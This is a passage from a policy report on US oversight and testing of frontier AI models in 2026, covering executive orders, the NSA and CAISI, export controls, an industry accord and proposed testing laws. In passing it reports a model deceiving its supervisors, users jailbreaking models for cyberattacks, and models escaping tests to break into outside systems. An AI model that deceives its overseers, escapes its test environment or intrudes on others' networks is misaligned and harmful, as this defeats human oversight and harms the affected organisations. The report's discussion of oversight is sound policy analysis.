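A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its supervisors, would not be a covered frontier model unless it also had the necessary cyber skills. Hickok (2026) says in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order also omits privacy, civil liberties and public safety. The Congressional Research Service sees a general shift from the safety of AI models towards security against attacks.

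Just Security defends the narrow scope on the grounds that cyber ability is unusually easy to measure. Evaluators can check whether a vulnerability exists and whether the model's attack works. Tests for biological weapons are more contested because evaluators can't safely let anyone carry out the whole task. Cyber risk was also the most immediate problem in the spring of 2026, when Mythos was finding thousands of flaws.

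This argument holds better for successes than for failures. In the article with Ferren, Vinh Nguyen notes that a model that looks ordinary on its own can become dangerous as part of a larger automated system. Nguyen would assess the whole system and include autonomous operations and scientific reasoning, but acknowledges that such a broad definition could overload the few people able to do this work.

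Cyber risks are measurable, which is a good reason to begin with them, but that doesn't make the other risks smaller. In its safety report on Mythos, Anthropic said the model could give specific, actionable information relevant to known chemical and biological weapons, and the company added filters for that reason. CAISI still had a mandate to test for those risks, but the new process gave developers no similar route for bringing a biologically dangerous model to trusted partners, such as vaccine makers, before its release.

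The separate tracks may also confuse companies. Tess deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues point out that CAISI had already been testing cyber capabilities, and that developers may not know which agency to approach about what. The order could have solved this by making CAISI the single point of contact for all tests, with the NSA handling the classified part. Biden's 2024 memorandum did roughly that.

### The NSA as author and judge of the standard

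The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The testing is also secret, so a researcher who suspected that the NSA had treated two companies differently could not check. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

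The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, because it can use a model's newly found flaws for both spying and defense. Jen Roberts, another contributor to deBlanc-Knowles et al., expects the benchmarking to give the government a significant intelligence advantage, because the government will learn the limits of what each model can do in an attack. Ropes & Gray warns that foreign developers may not want to give a model to an American spy agency.

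There are good reasons to give the NSA a large role, including its staff's experience with real attacks. Hickok accepts that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. The order also gives some of the authority to other agencies. The Treasury and CISA help design the process, and the Treasury, not the NSA, runs the clearinghouse that handles the flaws.

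The Federation would keep the benchmark secret but bring in outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI companies. Government agencies would still make the final decision. But the Defense Department funds much of the centres' work and contains the NSA, so the assessors would be much less independent of the agency whose judgment they were supposed to check than of the developers. The assessors would also need time, and the testers have at most 30 days before the partners receive the model.

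The Federation's other proposal is easier to adopt. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does and which systems it protects. Publishing them would reveal nothing about the benchmark. A rural hospital group could see whether it qualified, and a company that officials had rejected could at least compare itself with those they had accepted.

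## How the new American testing system has worked, June to December 2026

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August 2026 to design a voluntary process for testing models with advanced cyber abilities. Until then, officials dealt with new models case by case. Within four weeks of the signing, they had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, forced two Anthropic models offline and asked OpenAI to limit a launch.

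### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies.

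The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people would misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials also disagreed about who should do the work. The Journal described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

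Security is a good reason to withhold a detailed account of how an unreleased American model breaks into networks, but it is a weaker reason to withhold most of CAISI's recent reports, which were about Chinese models that anyone can download and test. Withholding those reports would hide little from an attacker and would mainly deprive American companies of warnings about models they were thinking of using.

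Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made a similar argument in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. His office released it on 30 June as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He wrote that its work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products, and that open findings were useful to the private groups that build AI benchmarks. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two bodies to work together. He sent copies of the letter, dated 26 June, to five more officials, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the director of the NSA (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

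It is unclear whether CAISI has resumed normal publication. The reported reason for the pause weakened in August, when officials finished designing the new process, but neither the White House nor CAISI is known to have announced that the pause is over. The British institute kept publishing, so in December Americans could read its detailed results for GPT-6.2 Astra but had no matching report from their own government.

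### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not give foreigners access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had publicly released Fable that week. It is a version of Mythos that is weaker in areas such as cyber, biology and AI research. Lutnick used export controls, which restrict transfers of sensitive technology to other countries. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export, and his directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

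According to a letter from five Democratic senators, published on 4 August in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), the ban took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Within hours, the company had switched off both models worldwide.

Lutnick reportedly acted after learning that users could jailbreak the models and use their cyber abilities. *Under the Radar*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, adds that officials feared military intelligence services in China or Russia would use them. On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access for selected partners, citing progress on safeguards and on reducing the risk of diversion to foreign users. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, eighteen days after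 imposing them.

The America First Policy Institute regards the episode as proof that the administration takes the security risks seriously. The senators accepted that the danger might have been real, but wrote that the government had later described its concern as a narrow jailbreak finding. Banning models on that basis would be difficult to do fairly, because the British institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025. A ban on any model with a known jailbreak could have covered the whole industry. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration, and the senators mention no formal directive in its case.

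The senators also warned that sudden bans push customers towards Chinese models. They cited the share price of one Chinese AI company, which roughly doubled after the June ban. That reflects what investors expected, but doesn't show whether customers switched. They also cited a company whose network OpenAI's models had broken into after escaping a test in July. The company used a Chinese model to investigate because an American one refused to help with the forensic work. Such refusals are a serious problem for defenders, but the senators offered no evidence that government pressure had caused them.

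### Three directors between April and July

CAISI had no stable leadership during these disputes. Collin Burns had left in April after four days, reportedly under pressure. Chris Fall took over that month and resigned in July, as the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026) notes that nobody gave a reason for Fall's departure after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, which is plausible given how quickly Fall had to replace Burns.

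Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of CAISI. Raman is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University whose research covers atomic force microscopy and electronics manufacturing. He had been sworn in at NIST three weeks earlier, on 30 June. The department said it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks, and that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. On 4 September, the American National Standards Institute's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) still described him as leading both organisations. No permanent director is publicly known.

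Raman may have more influence in Washington than a temporary director, since he runs the parent agency and the Senate has confirmed him. But he also has to manage the rest of NIST, and CAISI depends on negotiation. A developer that lends the government a model that lacks safeguards has to trust the people who will handle it, and in 2026 the person in charge changed twice in about three months.

### The unpublished framework

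On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the voluntary framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The official would not describe its contents. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agencies had met the order's deadline and that the tests measure what models can do in a cyberattack. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*).

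The government has not published a list of participants. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely because they already had testing agreements with CAISI. But the Treasury, the NSA and CISA designed the new framework, and a company could work with CAISI and decline to work with them. There is also no public list of the models that officials have reviewed under the framework.

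No company is known to have delayed a release because of the framework. The known cases of government pressure over American models, involving Mythos in the spring and Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June, all began before the framework was finished. Outsiders can't tell whether the process is working, with developers fixing faults before they become public, or whether companies are hardly using it.

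The reasons for keeping the benchmark secret do not apply to the testing procedure. A developer needs to know which office to contact, who will hold its model and how to dispute a finding, and an attacker would gain little from this information. In July, the European Commission published its own rules on access to models, which cover even the speed of the testers' connection.

The five senators asked for much of this information, including which officials make the decisions, under what legal authority, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. They also asked how the government distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from a dangerous ability, and whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days. The framework was still not public when CBS News ran its September story, about a week after that period would have ended.

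### Models that stay inside the company

The order's 30-day period for government access depends on when the developer plans to give the model to partners, but a company can use a model internally for months before it plans any release. The America First Policy Institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. OpenAI, for example, released o3 four months after announcing it.

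The same gap weakened the June export controls. Lutnick's letter covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by name, according to a reportedly leaked copy. The institute cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor to Mythos late that month. Foreign employees who could not use Mythos 5 might have been free to use the stronger model.

Developers can ask officials whether a model still under development is covered, but it is unclear whether this gives the government any access at that stage. The institute suggests three remedies:

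- extend the voluntary framework to any internal model that equals or beats the company's best on the classified benchmark
- require leading companies to give the government such models as soon as they reach that level
- have companies report regularly, perhaps every month, on their best internal models, the computing power these use and any security weaknesses

The third idea resembles the quarterly reports that the Biden administration proposed in 2024, although it would track ability as well as computing power. A think tank allied with Trump therefore wants something close to what he revoked. If a president made the reports compulsory, the argument over the Defense Production Act would probably return.

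### The September order and the industry accord

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House and signed two documents. One, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), was the order that renamed artificial intelligence for official use. The science adviser's 60-day deadline to draft a legal definition passed on 28 November.

The definition could have practical effects if agencies use it to decide which systems their guidance covers. If it included only the most powerful models, for example, NIST might have to explain whether its risk framework still applied to ordinary loan-screening software. The definition would not change the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409.

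The other document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, bears more directly on testing. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. In two pages, they agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino summarises:

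1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into systems by accident.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
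4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and the accord's text says governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

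None of the four layers gives a government tester a role. The outside auditor assesses the company's controls, not how dangerous the model is. An auditor could confirm that a company runs its biology tests on schedule without knowing whether a better test would reveal more. The layers also include no public reporting and no mandatory pre-release test. In 2023, seven companies promised the White House outside red-teaming before release and public reports on their models' capabilities.

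The accord is stronger than the 2023 promises in two respects. It covers training, so it should reach the internal models that the June order may miss, and it makes directors responsible for following up on warnings. It also names a danger that became real during the summer, when several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. The signatories include Meta, which was not one of the five companies with CAISI agreements in May, but not Microsoft, which was.

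Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to Duster (2026) in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. Vance and Bessent are also members, as Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Choosing Clayton moved AI policy further towards the security agencies, since he oversees the intelligence community, including the NSA. It could also give companies the single point of contact they lacked in June, if Clayton has enough authority to settle disputes between agencies.

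### The weaknesses in cryptography

In December the security agencies had to work with two rival companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, to handle mathematical weaknesses that each company had found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps payments and messages private and lets a computer check that a website or software update is genuine. Both companies had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and both told the US government first.

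On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The New York Times reported early that month that the agency had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA.

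The companies disclosed the discovery on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not name the affected algorithms or reveal their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, but both brought forward their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027. They did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks.

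Outsiders had some evidence beyond the companies' word. The Record reported that Britain's cyber agency, after a briefing from the Americans, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but Bitcoin's price still fell sharply.

The voluntary approach worked well here in important ways. Two competitors coordinated their announcement, the government could warn its own networks first, and an ally's experts checked the claim. But this depended on the companies choosing to report what they had found. The models were unreleased, so the 30-day access period might not have begun for either. It is not publicly known whether the August framework played any part.

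Because the NSA also breaks foreign codes, it may want a weakness to stay secret for longer than the people who run vulnerable systems would. No public rule determines when the companies must name the algorithms. Until they do, a hospital or bank can't be sure whether its systems are affected.

In an article that month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The case supports her argument, because if two companies found weaknesses separately, a third could too, and a pause in the United States would not stop a foreign developer. A short pause could still be useful because replacing cryptography takes time. Even these two companies, with all their engineers, did not expect to finish replacing theirs until 2027.

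### Proposals for compulsory testing

Several members of Congress wanted to require testing by law rather than rely on companies' goodwill. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July. According to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026), the bill would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment. A company would have to give the NSA access to a covered model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. This access would include the model's weights and the software needed to run it, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

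The NSA would then give guidance, which the company could ignore. Warner's bill does not require government approval or delay a release until testing is finished. A company that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day its model was available without the NSA's guidance, or $36.5 million over a year. That could be a small cost for a leading developer, although a court could impose a larger fine. The attorney general would first have to give the company notice and seven days to comply, so a developer could apparently launch without testing and avoid the fine by granting access within those seven days.

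The bill would improve on Executive Order 14409 in how it chooses models. A new board based at NIST would develop the technical evaluations and the NSA would run the tests, so the NSA would no longer both set the standard and judge models against it. The definition would also cover risks to public health and the economy. But the NSA has little obvious expertise in biology, and as King & Spalding describes it, the bill doesn't specify how classified reviews would work or who would settle disagreements about results. A model used only inside a company might also escape the duty, because it applies before a model enters commerce.

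Senator Mark Warner would add a voluntary system for reporting AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation safety, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Voluntary reporting can encourage candour about near misses, but companies could choose not to report the most important incidents.

In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Obernolte describing the draft as a step towards "a clear federal framework".

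The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a bill that would write CAISI into law and give private auditors a central role. Developers would publish safety reports before deploying new frontier models and report accidents to CAISI. CAISI would license independent organisations to audit the developers. Each violation could cost $1 million. Industry critics objected to what they called an "aggressive auditing regime" and to the data that developers would have to share.

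The FRONTIER Act also uses private auditors. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's own auditor, would report every year on whether they were still independent of the companies they audit. This addresses a real weakness, because an auditor that depends on a few large customers has a reason to please them. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier proposal. Three of the four kinds of incident would count even if nobody had been harmed.

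Leading AI companies proposed a different arrangement, a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Bessent reportedly discussed the idea with them. Such a body could hire specialists and change its tests faster than Congress can change a statute. But FINRA works under a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and AI has no equivalent, so the companies could end up supervising themselves.

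In September Semafor reported that only one bill had a realistic chance of passing before 2027. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were still writing it. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, which the June order leaves out. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its session ends in early January will lapse. King & Spalding thought Warner's bill was unlikely to pass in time in its current form.

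The most far-reaching plan came from Amodei, who heads a company it would regulate. In 2025, he had urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before a release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In November 2026, he went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

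| | What the developer must do | Who tests or audits | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; access is voluntary | NSA, with other agencies | Share its assessment |
| Secure AI Development Act | Give access 21 days before putting a model on the market | NSA, using a NIST board's evaluations | Fine a company that refuses access |
| Bill described by the Washington Examiner | Publish safety reports, report accidents and accept audits | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | Seek $1 million per violation |
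| Amodei's plan | Assess risks, admit evaluators and wait between generations | Outside evaluators, some inside the company | Block risky training |

Of these four, Amodei's plan deals most directly with internal models, because evaluators inside a laboratory could examine a system long before its release. It would also give the government a much stronger power than the other three would.

David Sacks, who in May had helped stop the first version of the June order from being signed, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The term describes companies bending regulation to their own advantage, often by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic would be helping to write rules for its competitors, and it can pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new company building its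 first frontier model.

But parts of the plan would work against Anthropic's interests. A compulsory wait would most hurt the company with the strongest model, which is sometimes Anthropic, by giving its rivals time to catch up. The plan is also aimed at frontier developers, so most small firms would not have to do anything.

Whether a testing law mainly benefits the largest companies depends a good deal on who writes the tests, who pays the testers and whether a newcomer can appeal. Voluntary arrangements carry the same risk of benefiting them. The September accord leaves companies to arrange their own audits, and a body like FINRA would give established developers considerable influence over its rules. If Sacks's main worry is that officials and a few favoured companies will make decisions between themselves, the private negotiations over Mythos 5 in June are at least as troubling as a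 published statute would be.
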